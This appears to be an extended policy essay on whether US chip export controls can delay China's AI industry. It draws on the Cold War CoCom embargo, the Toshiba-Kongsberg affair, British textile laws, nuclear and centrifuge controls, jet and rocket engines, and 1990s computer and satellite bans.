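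ASML's boom in sales to China has since faded. China's share of its machine sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026. In July ASML still raised its forecast for total sales, so demand elsewhere has more than made up for the loss. This weakens the argument that lost Chinese sales leave Western companies with less money for research, though the argument could become stronger again if the AI boom ended.

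### Whether AGI or self-sufficiency comes first

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the clearest argument that the controls will apply when they matter. In the project's scenario, AI begins to speed up its own development in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC is still well behind. China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if Washington keeps enforcing the controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to more equipment and components. The project agrees that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s.

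The early-2030s date is compatible with the project's later forecast of Chinese EUV machines near 2040, because China could make many chips by continuing to use imported DUV machines and improving its yields. Those chips would be worse than TSMC's, but China could have millions of them. How much they would help in a race would depend on how far TSMC and Nvidia had advanced by then.

Brookings argued in February 2026 that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near. It said AI progress had stalled, so Washington was giving up a large market and helping Chinese chipmakers for no good reason. Anthropic's Mythos showed about two months later that progress had not stalled, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on that. If AGI takes until 2040, China may by then have a chip industry that exports to other countries and that Washington can no longer restrict.

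Even then, China would not necessarily have more computing power than if there had been no controls, because without them its companies would have bought American chips. But Washington would have lost the ability to cut China off. That loss is an argument for saving the embargo until AGI is close, although McGuire's warning that a ban on chip sales works slowly applies here too. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that China would not have stayed dependent on Western technology indefinitely anyway, given its decades of industrial policy.

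Better AI could also help China become self-sufficient sooner. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and the AI Futures Project thinks coding agents could already help develop them. More powerful models might simulate experiments or run automated laboratories, although engineers would still have to make and test physical parts. Chinese engineers can use open-weight models for this work even if they never get access to the best American ones. ASML's engineers had no such help, so forecasts based on the company's history may be too late if AI improves quickly.

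## What the Western embargo on the Soviet Union achieved

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Supporters of controls cite CoCom because the Soviet Union never caught up in electronics, while critics point out that it obtained much of the banned technology anyway.

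### An embargo by gentlemen's agreement

CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. It began work in January 1950 with seven countries and had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan (Office of Technology Assessment, *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, 1979). Diplomats and technical specialists met in Paris and kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Most disputes were about industrial goods such as jet engines and computers, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agreed not to sell some industrial goods without permission, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to watch how buyers used the rest.

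CoCom's members considered requests for exceptions every week. Approval had to be unanimous, so any government could block a sale. In 1977 the members rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The low number of rejections may make CoCom look more lenient than it was, since companies had little reason to request exceptions they expected it to refuse. But governments also settled some awkward cases among themselves without telling the committee.

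American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under a 1951 law, any country that sold banned goods risked losing its aid, though Washington never withheld it. As aid fell and trade grew, the threat lost its force. The committee itself was tiny, with a staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989).

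During the Korean War the allies set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, whose embargo was stricter than the one on the Soviet Union until they dropped the difference in 1957. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* notes that ChinCom was meant to punish China for fighting in Korea, while CoCom was meant for a long competition with another superpower. Chinese policy discussions tend to focus on ChinCom, which may be one reason Beijing sees the present controls as punishment.

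### From products to know-how

In 1976 a Pentagon task force chaired by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that CoCom was guarding the wrong things. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy Report. It concluded that a country gains most from learning how to design and manufacture a product, which it seldom learns by buying the finished one. A government also cannot take back know-how once a rival has learned it.

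The task force wanted strict control of three kinds of export:

- detailed design and manufacturing instructions, especially when the seller also trains the buyer;
- "keystone" equipment, meaning the one special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line;
- products that come with sophisticated instructions for using or maintaining them.

It wanted to lift controls on most other products, except those of direct military importance. It also had little trust in buyers' promises to use equipment only for civilian purposes.

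The proposal was meant to simplify the controls but helped widen them. The Defense Department drew up a list of fifteen broad fields of critical technology, including software, sensors and computer networking (Lind and Mastanduno, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). A government can often tell a military truck from a civilian one, but making a good computer chip takes the same knowledge whether the chip is for military or civilian use.

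By Bucy's reasoning, the ban on EUV machines should matter more than the limits on Nvidia's chips, because a chipmaking machine can produce new chips for years, while a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power.

### How the Soviet Union copied IBM

Soviet computing shows what a country can and cannot do with copied technology. In the 1960s Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another, so users had to write much of their own software. IBM had solved this problem in 1964 with its System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. A leading Moscow institute praised the IBM design in a 1966 report, according to the Russian site computer-museum.ru. In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to import computers as part of a plan to build up domestic production, a choice Cappiello examines in a University of Maryland thesis. The Soviet Union and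 its allies then developed their own version of the IBM family, called Ryad.

Copying IBM's design had clear advantages, though some Soviet specialists thought it degrading. IBM had already shown that the design worked, and a compatible computer could run IBM's large stock of software. In *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), analysts at the CIA's Office of Economic Research thought the idea was sound but found the programme in serious trouble and at least three years behind schedule. Moscow seemed to have hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, but the analysts expected a few hundred.

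The programme had plenty of money and people. A senior Soviet scientist had estimated its cost at 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, compared with about $5 billion for IBM's original. Soviet sources said 300,000 people were working on it, while the whole American computer industry employed about 172,000. But in 1967 Soviet factories were not yet mass-producing integrated circuits, the chips the new computers depended on. The analysts thought secretly acquired IBM computers had probably helped engineers build a prototype sooner, but had not helped factories make thousands of the new computers.

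A later study, the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), found that IBM's technical documents had helped the Ryad engineers more than its hardware had, as the Bucy Report would have predicted. The results varied from factory to factory. An East German model ran IBM's operating system without changes, but Hungarians could not get an IBM program to run on one of the smaller Ryads. Customers also got poor maintenance and little help with software.

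The first Ryads went into production in 1972, about seven years after the IBM computers they imitated. The CIA expected the Soviet bloc to fall further behind, so that its computers in the late 1980s would match Western ones of the early 1970s. Lind and Mastanduno cite the historian Chris Miller's explanation that by the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, the West had moved on. A follower that only copies stays behind by at least the time it takes to copy. Copying computers took the Soviets years, but a Chinese laboratory that trains on an American model's answers may need only months.

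### The machines that quietened Soviet submarines

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, began selling advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union. The state-owned Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The buyer was a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to cut smoother propellers, which made submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track.

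The sellers did not need to smuggle anything. Galeev and Sastry report that Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and Norway's ministry listed the Norwegian exports as spare parts for a civilian plant. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind when it learned that French companies were already selling similar equipment.

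The affair became public in 1987, and Norwegian police soon found that the trade was much wider. Over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Pentagon estimated at least $1 billion. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023) gives a figure of up to $8 billion for new ways of tracking the quieter submarines. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* (Merton) traces a figure of $30 billion to the far-fetched assumption that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines. Even the lowest estimate is nearly 60 times the roughly $17 million that Toshiba's sale was worth, so a small leak can do great harm if it involves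 keystone equipment.

Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from selling to the United States for three years. Japan then began to enforce its export rules much more rigorously, according to a study published by the National Academies. The punishment improved enforcement, but only after the Soviet Union had received the companies' machines.

### How many years the embargo cost Moscow

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work and had served on Bucy's task force, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson wrote in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed progress. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.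 Lind and Mastanduno, who collect these judgements, conclude that the controls probably mattered but that their effect is hard to separate from other causes.

The size of the lag itself was in dispute:

| Period | Source | What it covers | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | CIA | general-purpose computers | about 7 |
| Mid-1970s | Defense Department, cited by Lind and Mastanduno | microelectronics | 10 to 12 |
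| Mid-1980s | Defense Department, cited by Lind and Mastanduno | microelectronics | 4 to 6 |
| Mid-1980s | Asia Times | electronics | at least 7 |
| 1986 | CIA, cited by Merton | semiconductor industry | 8 to 9 |

Estimates of the West's technological lead over the Soviet Union in the mid-1980s range from four to nine years, though they cover somewhat different things. The Defense Department wanted tighter controls, so it had reason to stress how much the lead had shrunk. It based its figures on documents from a Soviet defector and blamed the decline on Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology.

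The table doesn't show how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without an embargo. The CIA's 1986 report said export controls were only "possibly" a factor in the lag, which it attributed more to Soviet production and management. One of the agency's economists later recalled that the CIA had been "consistently bearish" about the controls, partly because the United States often failed to get other countries to adopt them.

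### Whether the Soviet economy was to blame

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and trying a new process could make them miss one. They had no competitors to fear and little reason to please customers. Military industry got the best engineers and equipment, but inventions and ideas seldom spread between it and civilian industry.

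There is plenty of evidence that the Soviet Union wasted Western technology. Merton describes a 1975 survey of Soviet design offices, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Many of the machines stood unused, and 85 percent of the offices still copied drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all competed for the same IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno write that managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers add the number and direction of turns to an instruction to open a valve.

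Changes in American policy allow a rough test. If the embargo had been the main cause of the Soviet lag, it should have shrunk when the rules loosened. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) note in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* that Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, and that the gap did not close. The test is weak because CoCom kept restricting the most sensitive goods throughout.

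The Defense Department's figures are also hard to reconcile with this argument. If the Soviet Union could not absorb foreign technology, stealing it should not have halved the American lead in microelectronics. Either the department exaggerated or the Soviet military absorbed technology better than the rest of the economy. Lind and Mastanduno themselves describe the military as reasonably capable of innovation. If the military did absorb technology better, the embargo may have been most useful in limiting Soviet weapons, as intended.

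Some writers give the embargo much more credit. Marks thinks it played a critical part in winning the Cold War, helped by the Soviet Union's own choice to trade little with the West. Galeev and Sastry say it "worked" despite leaks, but they do not estimate the delay it caused. Asia Times compares the Soviet Union with China, which got much easier access to Western technology in the 1980s. China built a large electronics industry, while the Soviet chip centre at Zelenograd fell behind despite heavy investment and spying. But China also opened its economy to foreign companies and markets over the same period, so the comparison cannot show whether it did better because of access to technology or economic reform.

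The embargo and the weaknesses of the Soviet economy probably made each other's effects worse. An airline that buys a computer lawfully also gets spare parts, repairs, training and new software, while one that obtains the same computer through a front company gets only the hardware and has to work out the rest. The Ryad programme lacked good maintenance and software, so some of the Soviet Union's apparent failure to absorb Western technology may have been a result of the embargo.

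### Longer lists and angrier allies

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: the list of controlled goods grows, banned goods get through, and allies quarrel. The milling machines are good evidence that banned goods get through, and so are the KGB agents, about a thousand by the early 1980s, who worked abroad to steal technology for Moscow. The evidence that lists grow and allies quarrel is more mixed.

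The list grew quickly at first, from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. It then shrank to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. These counts are crude, because one item can cover a single machine or a whole class of them. Still, the list seems to have grown when relations with Moscow were in crisis and shrunk when tensions eased.

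Lind and Mastanduno have better evidence from the later years. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to restrict personal computers, even though anyone could buy one in a shop. A National Academies panel concluded in 1987 that American controls covered too many products for officials to administer effectively. Lind and Mastanduno think the list grows for political reasons, because no politician wants to have approved the sale of a product that is later found in an enemy weapon.

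American controls on China have mostly grown too, but like CoCom's, they have also been loosened at times. Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and approved sales of the H200 chip.

The worst quarrel among the allies came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Western European governments were planning a gas pipeline with the Soviet Union, and Washington imposed sanctions that applied to European companies using American technology. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a close ally of President Reagan, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

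The allies may have cooperated well in withholding goods such as missile parts even while they quarrelled over the pipeline. *The Crumbling Embargo?*, a study of Western machinery exports to the Soviet Union, finds strong signs of close and effective coordination in the early 1980s. But the trade figures could not have revealed the milling machine sales, because the sellers had mislabelled the machines.

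The Match Act has started a similar quarrel, because it would let Washington impose its limits on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers if their governments did not adopt them within 150 days. In November 2026 the Dutch government formally rejected the bill, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both remarks appear in Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. The paper is Chinese state media and benefits from Western disputes, but it took most of its account from Reuters.

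The Dutch have more to lose than Europeans did in the 1980s. The Warsaw Pact never accounted for more than 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. More than 300 ASML machines are running in Chinese factories, and ASML's finance chief has warned that a complete ban on servicing them could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. China can also retaliate. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China adopted decrees this year threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might be unable to comply with both the sanctions and Chinese law.

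Even so, the Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China still stands. The allies agree on the most important machine but are arguing about older ones. Lind and Mastanduno would expect this, since they think cooperation lasts only while the list of restricted goods stays short. They also advise against reviving CoCom, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to take sides openly.

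### Whether China is a harder target

China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using foreign technology. Lind and Mastanduno point to solar panels, where China combined Australian research and Californian investment with its own large market and now supplies 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports. Chinese companies compete with one another and sell abroad, while the Soviet Union rarely exported its computers. China also recruits foreign engineers, while the Soviet Union attracted very few.

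Levin, Hsu and Cho thought in 2023 that China shared some of the Soviet Union's organisational problems and that these might protect the American lead better than export controls. As an example, Galeev and Sastry cite AI chips that Chinese companies and local governments stockpiled and used poorly. But Chinese AI models and chipmaking tools that have appeared since 2023 make the comparison with Soviet industry look weaker.

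Lind and Mastanduno take China's skill as a reason to expect less from controls than CoCom achieved. In the short run, that skill could instead make controls more effective. Suppose an embargo cuts the number of foreign machines a country can get from 100 to 50. The country loses the benefit of 10 machines if its factories make good use of a fifth of them, and of 40 if they make good use of four-fifths. Levin, Hsu and Cho similarly write that restricting technology makes no difference to a country that could not have innovated with it anyway. China's skill is a stronger reason to expect less from controls in the long run, because a country that learns quickly can also build its own replacements sooner.

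Today's chip industry is also easier to control than the industries CoCom dealt with. Hot Air's *Technology controls can strangle Russia just like the Soviet Union* (2022), which favours controls, argues that their success depends on how tight they are, how unusual the technology is and how few companies supply it. The Norwegian police suspected seven machine makers in five countries of breaking CoCom's rules. If one refused a Soviet order, another could fill it. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so one government can stop every sale.

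Chipmaking also changes quickly, which puts a country that has to copy at a disadvantage. A propeller mill bought in 1981 could keep making quiet propellers for decades, but a chip factory that took ten years to copy would be making chips several generations old. This makes controls on chipmaking machines more effective, though it helps less with controls on AI models.

CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, an advantage the present controls lack because Washington now negotiates with each ally separately. Lind and Mastanduno report that after the United States announced its chip controls, Chinese companies stockpiled chips, chemicals and machines before other governments brought in their own rules.

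### An arms race despite the technology lead

Whatever delay the embargo caused, it did not prevent an arms race. Lind and Mastanduno stress that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival even though its technology trailed American technology from the 1970s onwards. The Soviets did not need the best computers to build thousands of nuclear warheads. CoCom's members wanted to stay ahead in the arms race, so the fact that it continued does not mean that CoCom failed at its task.

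Leaks in the embargo may have made the arms race more expensive. In the 1970s the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. In 1982 the CIA argued that such gains forced American taxpayers to spend more on defence. By that reasoning, a tighter embargo would have saved the West money. But the embargo also gave Moscow a reason to develop its own technology. Levin, Hsu and Cho write that Soviet analysts wanted to end their country's dependence on foreign technology partly to protect it from economic warfare. Chinese officials could make the same argument for ending their dependence on American chips.

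A lag of several years in electronics could hold China back more in AI than it held the Soviet Union back in nuclear weapons. A country with old computers could still build warheads, but if McGuire is right, a country short of modern chips may soon be unable to train a leading model. Even so, the lag would not necessarily make China stop trying, since the Soviet Union kept competing for decades with worse computers than the United States had.

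## Other technologies that states tried to keep from rivals

The Soviet Union was an unusual target because it wasted so much of the technology it obtained. Governments have also tried to keep machines, weapons and know-how from rivals better able to use them. The relevant questions in each case are what they withheld, how long the target took to manage without it, and why it took that long.

Technology spreads slowly even when nobody tries to stop it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates that 139 countries took an average of 42 years to adopt 25 major technologies invented over the last two centuries. If a country catches up twenty years after an export ban, the ban may therefore have caused very little of the delay.

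### Britain's spinning machines

In the eighteenth century Britain tried to stop its new textile machines, and the workers who understood them, from leaving the country. Parliament legislated against the emigration of skilled workers in 1718 and against exports of textile machinery in 1774 and 1781. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a study of the records of the Board of Trade, which played a major part in enforcing these laws, finds that the laws became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and those on machinery in 1843.

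American merchants wanted Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machine, which he had patented in 1769. One of them, Moses Brown of Rhode Island, bought American-made copies, but nobody could make them work properly. He needed Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill. Slater arrived in 1789 and had Arkwright's methods working for Brown a year later, according to a textbook from Macmillan. The United States was therefore about 21 years behind. It had spent eight of those years at war with Britain, so Britain's export ban can't explain the whole lag.

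Thousands of other mechanics disguised themselves as labourers and sailed to America. At least three hundred were working around Philadelphia by 1812. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* describes William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who took British methods to what is now Belgium. Jeremy quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. Customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, and he answered with a line from a satirical poem, that whoever imposes an oath makes it.

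Smugglers also got machines out of Britain. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's article, notes that they loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Nobody would have sold that insurance if customs officers had caught most of the shipments. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) describes how foreign governments, from Bourbon France to Meiji Japan, smuggled blueprints and machines, hired British engineers and subsidised the use of British technology.

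Over time the technology depended less on individual craftsmen and more on machine tools, and British law adapted badly. From 1824 Britain let mechanics emigrate but still banned the export of many machines. Hansard records one speaker telling the Commons in June 1825 that he could not see why the two should be treated differently. A year later another complained that skilled machine makers were emigrating every day to build abroad the machines Britain could have sold (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*). He wanted the ban repealed, so he had reason to exaggerate.

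The American chip controls of 2022 avoid that mistake by covering both the machines and the "US persons" who might help a Chinese factory use them. The historians Krige and Daniels see this as part of an American effort to control know-how as well as goods, which began in the 1940s and became central to policy in the 1970s. Washington also has much more power over foreign companies than Georgian Britain had, because most of them want to keep doing business with the United States.

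### Bombs and centrifuges

In August 1946, the United States passed the McMahon Act and stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, its wartime partner. Britain tested its own bomb six years later, in October 1952. British scientists had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos and remembered much of what the law now kept from them. But they had no plutonium, so Britain had to build reactors and a processing plant to make it.

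The Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb but said in June 1959 that it would not send one. In the summer of 1960 it withdrew its advisers. China was then suffering a terrible famine, but it tested a bomb in October 1964. Before they left, the advisers had helped with a uranium enrichment plant, and China had physicists who had trained in Europe and the United States.

Neither refusal delayed its target by more than a few years. Both came after the target had learned a great deal from the country refusing to help.

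For later nuclear programmes, the main obstacle was usually getting enriched uranium. Early enrichment plants were enormous, but in the 1960s engineers developed a much smaller machine, the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to separate the form that bombs need. According to the National Security Archive, in 1960 the US secretary of state and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission began working with Western European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls.

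Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on centrifuge technology have stopped working. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that they had concluded technology was once a real barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s.

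Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces Kemp's description of a small enrichment plant. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million. It would also be very hard to detect.

Kemp's explanation is that centrifuge technology did not advance while countries became more capable. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with few people and modest equipment. A 1960s centrifuge can still enrich uranium for a bomb that destroys a city, so a country that starts late does not need the newest design.

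Iran's experience suggests that Kemp's account makes building centrifuges sound too easy. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* reports that when Iran confirmed in 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants, its secret programme had been running for more than 15 years and had started with blueprints and components from abroad. Kemp accepts that running a research programme is still hard. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own politics and bureaucracy, and says that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. The controls may therefore have mattered most against badly organised governments, which gives little reason to expect similar controls to hold back China.

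### Rocket engines and jet engines

In 1991 India arranged to buy cryogenic rocket engines from the Soviet Union, together with the know-how to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen and can lift heavier satellites. The United States objected that the technology could be used in missiles and imposed sanctions in 1992. The following year Russia, which had inherited the deal, agreed not to transfer the know-how but went on supplying finished engines. India had to develop its own engine, which failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, 21 years after Russia backed out of the transfer.

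The denial was narrow, and it seems to have worked for a long time because it covered the part India could not buy elsewhere. Some of the delay may have been India's choice, though, since its space agency had working Russian engines and could take its time over a replacement.

China's experience with jet engines shows that the same kind of learning can be slow even with the seller's help. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine. People expected production to start in about ten years, but *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, reports that the production line did not turn out homegrown engines until 2013. Western governments restricted arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, but Britain let Spey parts through for a while afterwards. Russia sold China whole engines and let Russian engineers advise inside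 Chinese factories.

Despite all this help, Holderness and colleagues estimate that Chinese engines have historically lagged by roughly 30 years, and say the engines last at most a quarter as long as Western ones. They think China lacks technical knowledge more than money. For ship turbines, which use similar but simpler technology, the lag seems to have been closer to 15 years.

In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder than it was a century ago, even though information now travels more easily. They compare China's attempt to copy American stealth fighters with Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War. China had foreign investment, huge trade and computer espionage to help it, so if any country could copy advanced weapons easily, China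 should have been able to.

Much of the knowledge needed to build modern weapons is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and seldom write it down. It is also spread among thousands of specialists. In Gady's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli lists flaws that can ruin a modern weapon, such as impurities in a cast turbine blade or small variations in the width of a cooling hole. A stolen design may not explain how to avoid them.

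Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) describes Fogbank, a secret material the United States made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. When the Navy needed more, the people who knew how to make it had retired or moved on without leaving adequate records. Making it again took more than a decade and $69 million.

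According to the same article, stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there", with only one or a few problems left to solve. Engineers on the American F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last tenth of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost, so stealing the solution to one of those final problems can save a rival a great deal of money.

In 2019 Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* reported that an engine for the J-20, China's most advanced fighter, had exploded in ground tests for reasons Chinese engineers could not work out. In January 2026 the J-20's manufacturer published pictures of the fighter flying with what appeared to be the WS-15, the engine designed for it, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*. The magazine thinks this narrows the gap with the American F-22 but does not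 close it. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* says the WS-15 is now entering service and may be more powerful than the F-22's engine, but has yet to prove reliable. China began developing the WS-15 in the late 1990s, so it took nearly 30 years to roughly match an American engine from around that time.

The Gillis' argument leaves open how much export controls contributed. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that legal barriers, including export controls, also stop technology from spreading. Governments would not need these barriers if complexity alone were enough. But the Spey took China 37 years even with a licence and British machinery, which suggests that refusing them would have added little. Controls matter more for machine tools, because Chinese engine factories still import the most complex ones from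 countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy, according to Holderness and colleagues.

In May 2025, during the dispute over rare earths, the United States suspended exports of jet engines to China for a few weeks. China's state planemaker, Comac, uses Western engines in its C919 airliner. *China must solve its jet engine puzzle to challenge Airbus, Boeing* (Liu, 2026) reports that Comac planned to deliver 75 C919s in 2025 and delivered 15. Such a short suspension is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 60 aircraft, especially as Airbus and Boeing also had trouble delivering. But it gave China another reason to want its own engine.

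The Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, has been in development since 2007. In December 2026 UDN's *陸C919國產發動機研發新進展*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the engine had passed most of its certification tests and could be approved in 2027 or 2028, with flight tests on the C919 to follow. Liu expects commercial use in 2030 at the earliest, 23 years after development began. A senior figure in the Chinese programme says engines usually need about 20 years, so most of the wait is the normal time it takes to develop a jet engine.

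### Computers, satellites and encryption

The United States has a worse record with electronics. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, wrote a list of failed American controls for the think tank CEPA. He argues that officials keep underestimating how easily other countries find substitutes, and that this hurts American companies.

In the 1990s the United States limited exports of computers above a speed threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Lewis writes that buyers could combine several chips that were each below the limit, and that ordinary chips improved so quickly that officials had to keep raising it. Apple mocked the rules in a 1999 advertisement that showed tanks surrounding one of its desktop computers.

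The present AI rules measure computing power in a similar way. The November rule on remote access deals with the first problem by adding up the chips that a data centre provides. Today's limits will also look low in a few years, however, so the second problem remains.

In 2015 Washington stopped Intel from supplying processors for several Chinese supercomputers, including Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with processors designed in China. The ban may have encouraged this effort, but it did not start it. The Sunway processors came from a line of Chinese chips that already powered an earlier machine in 2011, and designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it takes more than a year. TaihuLight therefore does not prove that a ban can backfire within a year, though people often cite it as proof.

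TaihuLight also needed only about 41,000 processors, whereas China's AI industry needs millions. A government can pay almost any price to equip one machine for national prestige, and it can tolerate awkward software if only a few expert teams use it. Sunway is therefore a good precedent for a single Chinese laboratory training one leading model, but a poor one for supplying a whole industry.

Satellites are Lewis's best example of a ban that hurt the country imposing it. In the late 1990s, the US government worried that China was improving its rockets by launching American-made satellites. It blocked exports of satellites and their components to China, including European satellites with American parts. European companies then developed their own components, with public subsidies, and advertised products as free of American controls. China later made its Long March rockets among the most successful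 in the world. American component makers lost business, and some left the industry.

The United States restricted exports of encryption software until the end of the 1990s, and foreign companies began to displace American ones. After it lifted the restrictions, American companies won the market back. Lewis presents the restrictions as another failure, which they were, but the case also shows that companies can sometimes regain a market they lost to export controls.

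He also cites drones. The United States refused to sell them to Turkey, which built its own and became a major competitor. Turkey's success suggests that the Gillis had been too confident about how hard drones are to build. Shortly before, in 2019, Mauro Gilli had said that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded and that reliable drones were much harder to develop than most people had thought. The Gillis' argument about complexity fits a stealth fighter much better than a cheap, expendable aircraft.

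Lewis overstates his case when he says that these controls did not affect what opponents could do, since he admits in the same article that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products worse. He also says that Washington has hoped for decades to keep China two generations behind in chips, without success. SMIC is now three generations behind TSMC, though his claim may be true of the 1990s. The few successes he accepts include the controls on military jet engine designs, which he says focused on know-how as much as on finished products.

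### The cases nobody remembers

The table gives the time between a state's refusal to share a technology and the target having its own working version. Cotton is counted from Arkwright's patent and the fighter engine from the start of Chinese development, because neither case began with a single refusal.

| Technology and target | What other states withheld | Years until the target had its own | What mainly set the pace |
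|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, United States | machines and skilled workers | 21 (1769 to 1790) | finding someone who could run the machines |
| Atomic bomb, Britain | American nuclear secrets | 6 (1946 to 1952) | building plants to make plutonium |
| Atomic bomb, China | Soviet advisers and a sample bomb | 4 (1960 to 1964) | Soviet help before the break, and trained physicists |
| Cryogenic rocket engine, India | know-how for making the engine | 21 (1993 to 2014) | learning by trial and error |
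| Fighter engine, China | advanced Western engines | nearly 30 (late 1990s to 2026) | materials, precision and reliability |
| Supercomputer processor, China | Intel processors | 1 (2015 to 2016) | Chinese work that began before the ban |

These are famous cases, and all six targets eventually succeeded. A country that failed would have no second date, so it would not fit in the table, even if a ban caused the failure. Countries that never tried are even harder to find.

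In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear programmes since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible. Sanctions have rarely stopped a programme once it was under way. Miller thinks scholars have misjudged sanctions because the successes are hard to see, since Washington has no need to punish a government that never starts a programme.

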